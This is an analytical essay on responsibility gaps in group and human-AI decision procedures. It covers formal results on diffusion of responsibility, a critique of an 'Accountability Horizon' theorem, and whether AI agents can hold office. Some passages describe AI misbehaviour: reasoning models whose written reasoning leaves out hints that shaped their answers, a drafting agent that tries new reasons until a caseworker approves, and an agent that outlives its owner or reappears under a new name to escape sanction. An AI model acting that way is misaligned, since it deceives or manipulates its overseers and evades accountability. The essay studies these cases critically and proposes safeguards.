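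A single rule can diffuse responsibility for one mistake and leave a responsibility gap for the opposite mistake. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, analyse the two-person rule for American missiles, where the president must authorise a launch before two officers turn their keys. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If an enemy attacks and the president decides not to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the failure to strike back. Even the president is not, because he could not guarantee that both officers would turn their keys. Similarly, an office that requires two approvals to stop a payment diffuses responsibility for wrongful stops and can leave a gap for wrongful payments.

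A president who refuses to launch still seems responsible for the absence of a launch. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) defines another form of responsibility that does apply to him, called "seeing to it". A party sees to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that power throughout, and took the step that removed the last chance of any other outcome. Shi's example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. When Beach asked for clemency in 2014, the governor could grant it only if a state board recommended it. If the board had refused, it would have seen to it that he stayed in prison, although it could not have ensured his release. Shi proves that neither form of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other, and that for some outcomes no party is responsible in either sense.

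### What changes when somebody decides last?

When parties act in turn and can see what happened before, they can often guarantee that a bad outcome is prevented, even if they couldn't when acting all at once. Jiang and Naumov describe a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men that must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose separately and all three colours differ, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, so both men are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible.

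Taking turns does not help in the clemency case. The board normally decides first, and the governor cannot overrule a refusal. But the board still could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival by supporting him, because the governor might have refused. Reversing the order only swaps their positions. Giving the last party more power does help. In 2015 Montana's legislature let the governor decide on clemency regardless of the board's recommendation, and Governor Steve Bullock freed Beach later that year. If he had refused, he would have been responsible under Jiang and Naumov's definition.

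Now suppose the appeals panel at the benefits office acts last and can restore any payment. If continuing the payment took two approvals and both approvers refused, a panel that upholds the mistake is responsible for it, which closes the gap. If stopping the payment took two approvals, the panel joins two approvers who were already responsible, so the claimant faces three parties who can blame one another. If the panel reviews every file and can order either result, neither approver can guarantee a result, so the panel alone is responsible.

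That last arrangement is tidy, but it frees a careless caseworker of all responsibility. It is also expensive, so panels usually see only the cases that claimants bring. If a claimant who needed two approvals never appeals, the responsibility gap returns, because neither approver could have saved the payment alone, the claimant could not be sure of winning, and the panel never had the case.

A panel also needs to know enough to use its power. In an example from Naumov and Tao, Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. He could have got the other result by picking the other straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for not doing so. When information is incomplete, Naumov and Tao therefore hold a party responsible only if it had a way to prevent the outcome and knew what that way was. A panel is in Bob's position if it wants to restore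 only the payments that the office stopped wrongly but receives files without the decisive letter.

### Does somebody always need the final say?

Naumov and Tao studied which procedures for yes-or-no decisions avoid gaps. The parties decide in one or more steps. Several parties may act at once within a step, and everyone knows what happened in earlier steps. A procedure is gap-free if, for every possible outcome, at least one party is counterfactually responsible. Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure is gap-free exactly when every route through it includes a step at which one party could force either outcome.

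They call such a procedure an "elected dictatorship". The dictator rules on only one decision and may be a different party on each route. In their simplest example, a dean can decide a matter herself or pass it to three academics, who vote by secret ballot. By this definition, no academic is ever responsible, because none can guarantee either result. The dean is responsible for whatever they decide, even if she passed on an unpopular decision to avoid responsibility, because she could have imposed either result at the outset.

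A decisive party prevents a gap because whoever could have imposed either answer could have imposed the one that did not happen. The other half of the proof is by contradiction. We follow any route through a gap-free version of the benefits procedure to the first step where someone can guarantee an outcome. Suppose that the caseworker can guarantee at this step that the payment continues, but cannot guarantee that it stops.

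1. She makes a move that keeps her guarantee. Because she could not guarantee a stop, the others can respond in a way that still leaves her unable to guarantee one.
2. This can repeat at every later step, until the payment continues.
3. While she could guarantee that it continued, nobody else could guarantee a stop, because two parties cannot guarantee opposite results at the same time.
4. Nobody could guarantee anything before she could. So nobody ever had a sure way to stop the payment, and nobody is responsible for the fact that it continued.

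This contradicts the assumption that the procedure is gap-free, so the caseworker must have been able to settle the matter either way at that first step.

A companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), proves a related result for procedures in which the parties act strictly in turn, each knowing all earlier moves. If such a procedure avoids diffusion, meaning that it never makes two parties responsible for the same outcome, it must also be an elected dictatorship. If there are only two parties, one of them must be able to dictate the result from the start. The American rules for making laws allow diffusion. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. However, the model treats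 Congress as a single actor, so it omits that an override needs two thirds of each chamber while passing a bill normally needs only a majority.

These theorems support part of Hamilton's case for a single executive, because they show that his worry about mutual blame does not depend on anyone's bad character. But a party that settles one case can still have to explain itself to a forum afterwards, and the power to settle cases can rotate, so the theorems do not show that every organisation needs a boss with unlimited power. The theorem about gaps also fails once there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the caseworker may rule out one of three options (continue, reduce or stop) and the supervisor then picks from the other two. The caseworker could have ruled out whichever option the supervisor picked, so somebody is always responsible, yet neither can always impose the option they want.

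### Why some procedures pass an easier test

Jiang and Naumov nevertheless find many gap-free procedures in which nobody has the final say. They say the earlier results apply only to the classes of procedure those papers examined. Differing definitions explain much of the disagreement. Naumov and Tao require a responsible party for every outcome, good or bad, while Jiang and Naumov require one only when something has gone wrong.

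If both factories pollute and the fish die, both are responsible, so there is no gap under Jiang and Naumov's definition. If neither pollutes and the fish live, nobody is responsible for their survival, because neither factory could have guaranteed their death. Naumov and Tao's definition counts that as a gap. Jiang and Naumov's more lenient test is enough for an organisation that has only one kind of mistake to worry about. The benefits office can make two kinds, stopping a payment it should continue or continuing one it should stop, and a procedure that passes the test for one may fail it for the other.

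Jiang and Naumov also studied how hard it is for a computer to check a procedure in which each party acts once, in a fixed order. Thirty yes-or-no choices combine in more than a billion ways, so a complete table of possibilities quickly becomes very large. A logical formula can describe the same procedure compactly, but the computer must then work out what the formula implies.

Confirming that there is no gap means showing that *for every* combination of choices that ends badly, *there exists* an action some party could have taken such that, *for every* later response by the others, the outcome would have been acceptable. Computer scientists call problems with these three alternating layers Π₃ problems, and Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for gaps is among the hardest of them. Checking for diffusion involves only two layers, which makes it a Π₂ problem, and it is among the hardest of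 those. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither defect is also only a Π₂ problem.

No known method can quickly check every large design for gaps, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This matters for a network of AI agents whose permissions change every week, because each change requires a new check. This limit applies to the worst cases, however. Three parties with two choices each have only eight combinations, which a clerk can check by hand, and software may handle many larger designs that have a simple structure. A designer can also skip the search for gaps by giving one party the final say, but this concentrates power.

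### Responsibility for the gap itself

Sometimes nobody is responsible for a mistake, but somebody is responsible for creating that situation. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with a harsher version of the factory example. Two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides before factory B. If A dumps its waste, the fish die and nobody is counterfactually responsible. A could not have ensured that the fish survived by holding back, because B might have dumped its own waste, and B acted too late to save them.

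But A could have ensured that somebody was responsible. If A had held back, B would have had the power to save the fish and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. In their example from academic conferences, a reviewer who fails to read a paper the chair gave him is responsible, but if the chair never gave the paper to any reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. A director who never assigned anyone to check the drafting agent's proposals would also be second-order responsible, as would a clemency board that refuses before the governor can decide.

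Second-order responsibility can have gaps too, in which case one can look for a third-order responsible party, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once in a fixed order, and an acceptable outcome was possible, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. This guarantee depends on the parties acting in turn. If the board and the governor submit sealed decisions at the same moment, neither can ensure that the other will be responsible, so neither is responsible at any order.

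In a long chain, the responsible party may be so remote from the result that calling it responsible means little. The factory example suggests a deeper problem. Factory A released enough poison to kill every fish, and most people would say it was plainly responsible for their deaths. A would also clearly count as a cause under Thompson's test, which disregards other acts that would have been sufficient.

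Another approach is to hold responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented the outcome by acting together. In the clemency case, that group is the board and the governor. This closes the gap, but Jiang and Naumov point out that it brings back diffusion of responsibility, since each member can still blame the other.

### Degrees of responsibility

All the rules so far give a yes-or-no answer. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead measure how close the outcome came to depending on a party's action. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the outcome to depend on that action. The party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if its action was not a cause.

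Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Any one voter's vote would have been decisive only if five others had switched, making the result 6 to 5. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted against the candidate have a degree of 0.

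Under counterfactual responsibility, nobody is responsible for the 6 to 5 result if everyone votes at once, because no voter could have guaranteed a different result whatever the others did. Chockler and Halpern instead keep the other votes as they were and ask whether changing one vote would have changed the result. The table applies both rules to decisions in which everyone acts at the same time.

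| Decision | Who had a sure way to prevent the result? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping takes two approvals; both approve | Both approvers | 1 each |
| Continuing takes two approvals; both refuse | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Two of three reviewers vote to stop | Nobody | 1 for each who voted to stop, 0 for the third |
| Three of three reviewers vote to stop | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Election won 11 to 0 | Nobody | 1/6 each |
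| Election won 6 to 5 | Nobody | 1 for each majority voter, 0 for the others |

The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A forum that used them to divide compensation would have to rescale them. If it used them to set penalties, it would treat an official more leniently because more colleagues had made the same mistake.

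Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the parties' intentions and available alternatives, though they think a moral judgement needs both. The measure can also ignore the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a 2014 paper on the same measure, describes a voter with 1,000 votes and another with one, who both back the winner. If the model allows the first voter to split his votes evenly, that one change would make the second voter's vote decisive, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the model does not allow the split, her vote could never be decisive and her degree is 0. The result therefore depends on what the modeller treats as possible, much as in the case of the lorry.

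The degree of responsibility also doesn't account for what a party knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it believed before it acted. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows which he has. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court might use what a party should have known instead of what it did know. If a caseworker never learned that the drafting agent confuses claimants with similar names, she has no blame for such a mistake based on what she believed. But if the office had circulated a warning, she may have a good deal of blame based on what she should have known.

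The same measure is useful in engineering, but the low degrees of responsibility that engineers want can conflict with accountability. Chockler and Halpern note that a system tolerates faults well if no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome, because then no single failure is decisive. Extra reviewers can protect the claimant from one person's mistake in the same way. But when a mistake gets past all of them, each reviewer is further from having been decisive, and so less responsible by this measure.

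### Three judges who disagree about the reasons

Voting can also obscure who is responsible when a decision rests on several findings. Suppose the law lets the office stop a payment only if the claimant's income rose above the limit *and* she failed to report the rise. Three judges hear her appeal.

| | Did her income exceed the limit? | Did she fail to report it? | Was the stop lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
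| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. If the panel votes on the result, the claimant wins two to one, although a majority accepts every finding that would justify stopping her payment. If it votes on the findings and then applies the law, she loses, although two of the three judges think she should win. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

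Jiang and Naumov describe a committee that judges job candidates on several criteria. Every member may find a candidate unacceptable because he fails one criterion. But if they disagree about which one he fails, a majority may find that he meets each of them. If the committee votes on each criterion separately, it would then appoint someone whom every member wanted to reject.

In a vote of this kind, a member almost never has a sure way to prevent the appointment. According to Jiang and Naumov, researchers who study the dilemma therefore decide who is responsible by asking whether a member failed to take the action that was most effective in preventing the result. Using a standard of this kind, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 that only a dictatorship can avoid both responsibility voids, their term for gaps, and what they call fragmentation, in which different members are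 responsible for different aspects of the result.

Fragmentation seems a much smaller problem than a gap or a dictator. If the panel upholds the stop by voting on the findings, Judges A and B can answer for the finding about income, and Judges A and C for the finding about reporting. The claimant can then challenge each finding with the judges who made it, if they sign their reasons, as appeal court judges usually do. However, no majority will defend the result as a whole.

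### Should the group itself answer?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the discursive dilemma to argue that some groups can be responsible in their own right. In 2002 they proved that the dilemma extends beyond majority voting. No method of combining judgements on connected questions can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all members and all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

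A group that must act on its judgements and defend them over time has to keep them consistent. It therefore needs a procedure that will sometimes commit it to a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has judgements of its own, which nobody can infer from the members' opinions on the same question. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that it can be responsible under the same conditions as a person. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. A benefits office with written policies, access to evidence and power over its staff can plausibly meet all three conditions.

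List and Pettit also give a practical reason for holding groups responsible. Individual members may have good excuses, such as ignorance or pressure, for their parts in a serious wrong. If only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that a group did harm and nobody had to answer for it. List and Pettit discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. A prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed because the law at the time required proof that a sufficiently senior individual was guilty.

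Critics object that the members then escape responsibility. If the benefits office is fined, taxpayers pay, while the managers who set impossible deadlines keep their jobs. Members could also exploit the discursive dilemma by voting on the findings and then telling the claimant that the panel, not they, had decided against her. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has warned that people who blame a corporation may overlook the individuals who brought about the wrong.

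List and Pettit reply that a group's responsibility and its members' responsibility do not cancel each other. Members can still be held responsible for designing the group's procedures, for how they voted and for what they did in its name. This reply is right in principle, but a forum has limited time, and a settlement with the organisation is often easier to get than findings about its staff. The group is best placed to repay the claimant and correct the procedure. If the forum asks for nothing more, the members avoid responsibility, so it also needs to ask who chose the procedure and who knew it was producing mistakes.

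## Does greater AI autonomy make it impossible to assign responsibility?

An organisation can often close a responsibility gap by changing who decides, or in what order. In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Haileleol Tibebu claims to prove that some gaps cannot be closed this way. According to the paper's Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, once the AI agents in a feedback loop with people are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for certain outcomes without breaking a basic condition of legitimacy. If the theorem holds, audits and clearer job descriptions would not help, and the organisation would have to give up either some of the agents' autonomy or one of the conditions.

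The last step of the proof is correct, but the earlier steps rely on an odd definition of foreseeability and a lemma (a preliminary result) that fails in simple cases.

### Four conditions and a measure of autonomy

For each type of outcome, Tibebu assigns every human and AI participant a share of responsibility between 0 and 1. A legitimate division must meet four conditions for every type.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
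|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only a participant whose action affected the probability of the outcome can have a share | If *rᵢ* > 0, then *cᵢ* > 0 |
| Foreseeability | No share exceeds the probability that the participant could have given the outcome | *rᵢ* ≤ *pᵢ* |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant has a share of some minimum size | *rᵢ* ≥ τ for some *i* |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 | Σ*rᵢ* = 1 |

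*rᵢ* is the share of participant *i*, and *cᵢ* is the effect of its action on the probability of the outcome. The probability *pᵢ* is conditional on the participant's own action and everything it knew when it acted. The minimum τ can be any fixed number above zero.

The measure of autonomy is the product of two numbers. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent does something outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains after learning the supervisor's beliefs. In a hypothetical hospital, a diagnostic model has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, which gives 0.255. A treatment recommender has values of 0.25 and 0.70, which gives 0.175. The loop that contains both has the lower of the two products, 0.175.

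Because the loop's score is the lowest autonomy figure among its agents, it would drop to 0 if the hospital added a program with no autonomy, such as one that only reformats the doctor's notes. Strangely, the theorem would then no longer apply, however freely the other agents acted.

Epistemic autonomy also depends on the supervisor as much as on the agent. If the supervisor learns to read the agent's reasoning, its epistemic autonomy score falls even though its behavior hasn't changed. Tibebu says that transparency cannot restore accountability without reducing autonomy, but this measure makes that true by definition for any transparency tool that works.

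The theorem applies only to a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Suppose the drafting agent at the benefits office proposes to stop a payment, the checking agent comments, the caseworker responds, and the drafting agent revises its proposal based on her response. These three form a loop. If the drafting agent never saw her response, influence would run one way and the theorem would not apply.

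### How the proof works

Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and *A* its autonomy score.

1. The loop produces some outcome that only its participants can affect. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share of the responsibility for it.
2. To foresee this outcome, a participant must predict what the others will do. An autonomous agent acts partly on private information, which limits such predictions. Lemma 1 concludes that no participant can give the outcome a probability above 1 − *A*.
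3. By the foreseeability condition, each share is therefore at most 1 − *A*, and all *n* shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *A*).
4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. If *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, then *n*(1 − *A*) is less than 1, so they cannot.

With three participants and an autonomy score of 0.8, each participant can be assigned at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together that is at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 is left unassigned. Tibebu calls the threshold 1 − 1/*n* the Accountability Horizon, which is about 0.67 for three participants.

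This calculation includes the AI agents' shares of responsibility. At an autonomy score of 0.5, the three participants in the benefits office could together carry up to 1.5, so the office counts as governable. But the caseworker could carry at most 0.5, and the rest would have to go to the two AI agents, which cannot be held accountable. Even a loop below the horizon may therefore lack what most people mean by accountability.

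### One person and a 10 percent risk

Suppose a caseworker, using no software, stops a payment although she knows there is a 10 percent chance that the claimant is entitled to it. The claimant turns out to be entitled. Under the foreseeability condition, the caseworker's share of responsibility for the wrongful stop is at most 0.1. Nobody else took part, so 0.9 remains unassigned. People might disagree about whether the risk was reasonable, but hardly anyone would say she is only a tenth responsible because the chance of error was one in ten.

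This problem also arises when several participants act together. The benefits office has three participants in its loop and four possible outcomes, since it can stop or continue a payment, rightly or wrongly. Each participant's probabilities for the four outcomes add up to 1, so the caps across all participants and outcomes add up to 3. Completeness requires a total of 1 for each outcome, or 4 overall. No division can satisfy both the caps and completeness, even if the agents have no autonomy and there is no loop. The same conflict arises whenever there are more types of outcome than participants.

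Tibebu claims that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon. The proof gives each participant a share in proportion to its *pᵢ*, which works only if these probabilities add up to at least 1. The only justification for this requirement is that the participants' foresight must account for all the responsibility, which assumes the point at issue. Rare outcomes break the conditions both below and above the horizon, so the paper's "sharp phase transition" does not exist.

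Tibebu bases the cap partly on a theory in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that scales liability to the probability that a defendant caused the harm. But the cap uses a different probability, the chance beforehand that the harm would occur. Suppose a factory's fumes raise each neighbour's chance of an illness from two in a thousand to five in a thousand. If a neighbour falls ill, there is a 60 percent chance that the fumes are the cause, so the tort theory would make the factory pay for 60 percent of the harm. The cap would limit its share to 0.5 percent, the chance of illness beforehand. The cap is also based on the Kantian principle that "ought implies can". But that principle concerns whether the caseworker could have refrained from stopping the payment, and she could have.

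It would be more reasonable to limit responsibility according to control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control an outcome. It recommends that organisations list exactly which changes in the system each role they call accountable can control. If a role has more responsibility than control, the organisation can move that responsibility to whoever has the control. By this test, the caseworker who could have let the payment continue is fully responsible for stopping it.

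Judging culpability requires a standard of duty as well as knowledge of causes and probabilities. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a method for auditing failures in systems of AI agents. In the paper's tests, changing only the duty standard, with the causal facts held fixed, changed the verdict on culpability in 69.8 percent of cases. The paper concludes that an auditor should always state the standard along with the verdict.

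### The gap in Lemma 1

Lemma 1 connects autonomy to foreseeability. Its proof limits a participant's information about the outcome to a fraction 1 − *A* of the total uncertainty, then concludes that the participant cannot give the outcome a probability above 1 − *A*. This does not follow, because a likely outcome is easy to predict without any special information. If the office continues 95 percent of payments, a caseworker who knows nothing about the drafting agent's reasoning can still give the next payment a 95 percent probability of continuing.

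The appendix to the paper includes an inequality that allows for this:

*p* ≤ base rate + √(information ÷ 2)

The base rate is the overall probability of the outcome. With no information, a participant's *p* can still be as high as the base rate. But the appendix then gives the limit as 1 − *A*, without explaining why the base rate no longer appears.

A case with two outcomes shows that the lemma is false. Suppose the payment can only stop or continue, and the loop's autonomy score is 0.8. If nobody outside the loop can affect the probability that the payment stops, nobody outside can affect the probability that it continues, so Lemma 1 applies to both outcomes. The caseworker could then give each outcome a probability of at most 0.2, but her probabilities must add up to 1 because one of the two must happen. The same contradiction arises at any score above 0.5, and the horizon is never below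 0.5 because a loop has at least two participants.

In some cases, every participant's foresight will be too low for the shares of responsibility to add up to 1. This happens only when the outcome looked improbable to everyone, as it did to the caseworker who took a 10 percent risk, and AI autonomy is at most one reason why it did.

### Who is outside the loop?

The proof also works only if no outsider can affect the outcome. But an outsider's action can change the inputs to the decision rules inside the loop, even if the appendix is right that it leaves the rules themselves unchanged. The paper's hypothetical trading firm has ten people and eight AI agents, whose dense connections form 77 mixed loops. Yet the calculation uses a single loop of three, as though the other fifteen participants had no influence on it.

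In the benefits office, the director sets the time allowed for each file and the vendor sets the score for suspicious files. Both are outside the loop, but their choices affect which payments stop. If the analysis takes those choices as fixed, it will leave these people out and find too few people to hold responsible. AIhub's commentary warns against a similar omission, in which people attribute a failure to a system's "autonomous nature" and draw attention away from the human decisions behind its training, permissions and deployment.

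### Do the shares have to add up to 1?

Tibebu defends completeness by citing joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. This rule prevents a loss from going unassigned, but if three wrongdoers are each liable for the whole loss, their shares add up to 3 rather than 1.

*Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide. A person's responsibility depends on their relation to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. If a second caseworker knowingly signs the same wrongful order to stop a claimant's payments, the first does not become half as responsible. Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) goes further and proposes holding everyone in a network fully responsible by default for harm the network causes, even if no individual action was wrong. A fixed total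 is more plausible for compensation, since the claimant should recover her arrears only once, however many people are responsible.

Tibebu responds to doubts about completeness by requiring the shares to add up to only some fraction γ of the total responsibility. The horizon then moves to 1 − γ/*n*. If three participants must together account for 60 percent of the responsibility, the horizon rises from 0.67 to 0.8. This still treats responsibility as a fixed total but allows part of it to go unassigned.

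### What the 3,000 cases tested

To test the theorem, Tibebu generated 3,000 simulated groups of five people and five AI agents, with random autonomy scores and connections. Responsibility went unassigned in every group above the horizon and in none below it.

The simulation computed the unassigned share as 1 − *n*(1 − *A*), which is positive exactly when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. That is also the definition of being above the horizon, so the test could have exposed a programming error but could not have refuted the theorem. The simulated participants made no decisions or predictions. Tibebu acknowledges that the experiments confirm only the model's internal consistency, and that applying the model to deployed systems would require measuring the autonomy of real agents.

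The worked examples are also hypothetical, and none of them, as first described, crosses the horizon. The paper opens with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' protocol, and argues that existing frameworks cannot determine who is accountable when a patient dies. A simplified version of this hospital scores 0.175, far below its horizon of 0.67. The agent that allocates resources does not count towards the score, because it shares a loop only with another AI agent. The trading firm scores 0.621, and crosses the horizon only when its agents are assigned more autonomy, which raises the score to 0.700.

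### One-way structures and groups

Tibebu concedes that the theorem does not apply to one-way structures. In one example, twenty officials and staff review the output of four AI systems, which receive no feedback until the decision is over. Tibebu infers that such structures are governable at any level of autonomy, but this is too optimistic. Solozobov describes an agent that assigns tasks but sees little of how its sub-agents reason, while the sub-agents control the work without knowing its wider purpose. Neither is clearly responsible for the result, even in a one-way structure.

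The theorem also leaves out loops that contain only AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that write, defend and test software without any human taking part, and argues that answerability there "has nowhere to land". That claim overstates the problem, since somebody chose to run the loop and could presumably have stopped it. But accountability seems harder to assign in a loop with no human inside than in one with a caseworker.

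In traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, responsibility can belong to people collectively. Tibebu also concedes that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole helped to cause the outcome. But the foreseeability condition would have to change as well, because the paper assumes that anyone with no causal effect on an outcome also has zero foresight of it, so outsiders would still have a cap of zero. That assumption is implausible, since people can foresee a sunrise without having any effect on it.

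*Human-Algorithm-Hybrids as (Quasi-)Organisations?* discusses whether an association of people and algorithms could itself be held responsible. It would need to meet the same tests as any other group agent, and its human members could likewise use it to avoid responsibility themselves.

The theorem seems to have attracted little published comment. Blanchette, who says he reached the result independently, accepts it in a preprint and applies it to legal proceedings over criminal risk scores, discrimination by algorithms and AI-assisted medicine. He argues that institutions should refuse to create authority where they cannot support attribution. The proceedings may well show that courts struggle to establish what an AI system contributed. That would not confirm that assigning responsibility is impossible, because rules about who must prove what let courts decide a case even when a fact remains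 uncertain.

### Keeping the reviewer's answer out of the loop

Moral crumple zones are a danger whether or not the theorem holds. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) compares ways of involving a person in an automated decision. These arrangements can fail, often for reasons beyond the person's control, and the paper argues that the law should account for these differences instead of scapegoating the person.

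Tibebu advises organisations to avoid small feedback loops, for instance by preventing AI agents from seeing and adapting to a reviewer's responses within the same decision. One sentence in the paper reverses the effect of size, but under the formula the horizon is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The formula favours large loops because it adds up the caps on each participant's responsibility. At an autonomy score of 0.8, each cap is 0.2, so three participants can carry only 0.6 of the responsibility, while ten can carry 2. In a real investigation, seven extra participants would usually make it harder to find out who was responsible, so an office should not enlarge its loops to satisfy the formula.

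The advice about adapting to reviewers is better. Suppose the drafting agent proposes stopping a payment because of unreported income, and the caseworker rejects the proposal. The agent proposes the same stop because of a missing form, and she rejects that too. It then cites a late reply to a letter, and she approves. The agent has searched for a reason she would accept, so her approval is weak evidence that the payment should stop. If the office keeps only the final version, the appeals panel will not know that she refused twice.

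The office could lock the wording of each proposal before the caseworker reads it, keep every version, and require new evidence before the agent can propose the same stop again. The agent could still learn from her rejections between cases, once somebody had checked what it learned. These rules would slow useful corrections, such as changing a wrong date that the caseworker spots at once. The office could let her correct such errors herself, provided the record shows what she changed.

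## Can an AI agent hold office and be held accountable?

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given one the title of board member. Whether such a system can be accountable depends on how many of the steps in Bovens's definition it can complete. It would have to give a forum a true account of its conduct, answer questions, accept correction and bear a consequence that matters to it or deters others.

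### Which steps can an agent meet?

An agent can always produce an account of what it did, but the account may not be true. Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are out of date, but a forum still has good reason to check an agent's explanation against the logs. People misreport their reasons too, but unlike the drafting agent, a caseworker who lies to the appeals panel risks losing her job.

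Questioning an agent is in one way easier than questioning a person. The panel can run the drafting agent again on the same file with one letter removed, see whether it still proposes to stop the payment, and repeat the test a hundred times with other small changes. This works only if the office has kept the same version of the agent and everything the agent read. If the vendor has updated the model since, the panel is questioning a different version. Even the original version may keep no memory of the case, and will then work out a plausible reason from the file, as someone new to the case would.

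Correction suits software well. A vendor can change every copy of an agent overnight, while retraining twenty caseworkers may take months. The panel cannot make the change itself, though, and a change that fixes one mistake can cause others. (Whether agents reliably obey their owners is a separate question, which researchers test directly.)

The remaining element of accountability is consequences. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes four purposes of sanctions: deterring others, satisfying people's need for justice, removing a faulty agent and reforming it. Removal and reform require only that somebody can switch the agent off or alter it. Deterrence is harder, though an agent whose task is to earn money might avoid actions that put its funds at risk, because losing them would hinder the task. The drafting agent has no such goal, but its vendor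 does, so a fine will deter mistakes only if it costs the vendor enough to matter.

### The case for holding only people and organisations accountable

The traditional view is that an AI agent is a tool, and that the people and organisations behind it must answer for what it does. Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister who gave the virtual minister its title, defended this view at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility, and that every decision that affects the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable.

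Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave a legal argument for the same conclusion in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They warned that if a machine were a legal person, people could use it to escape their own liabilities, and anyone the machine wronged might have no effective remedy against it.

Leibo and colleagues object that sometimes no human can be found to answer for an AI agent. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Other owners might hide behind anonymous shell companies. Even an identifiable owner may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, and so keep the profits while others bear the risk. Requiring a human to answer for every agent could also lead a forum to hold the nearest person accountable, who may be a moral crumple zone.

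Leibo and colleagues reject the obvious solution of requiring every agent to have a registered human or corporate sponsor, because they expect missing sponsors to be common. They offer no count of agents without sponsors to support this prediction. Even an agent without an owner needs servers, a bank account and usually a model that some company runs. A government could order the companies that provide these to cut the agent off. That would stop the harm without making the agent a legal person, but it would not compensate anyone.

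### The case for limited personhood

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and recombine. A society could allow an agent to be sued and to hold assets without giving it the right to vote or having to decide whether it is conscious.

Their main precedent is maritime law. A shipowner may live abroad or behind several companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can seize the ship and sell it. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's working capital or revoke its right to operate. Either penalty requires what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, a stable identity through which others can find the agent and impose consequences on it.

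But a ship cannot copy itself. An agent under sanction could reappear under a new name, like a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens next door. Leibo and colleagues accept that institutions would have to recreate the friction that bodies and social ties provide for people, and they suggest two ways to do so:

- In an individualist system, a registrar ties each agent to a permanent identity, verifies its operator and its code, and may demand a deposit. The sanction falls on the agent that did the harm.
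- In a relational system, an agent can operate only as part of a known organisation, with a supervisor who has agreed to monitor it. If it causes harm, its supervisors and peers may face weaker sanctions as well.

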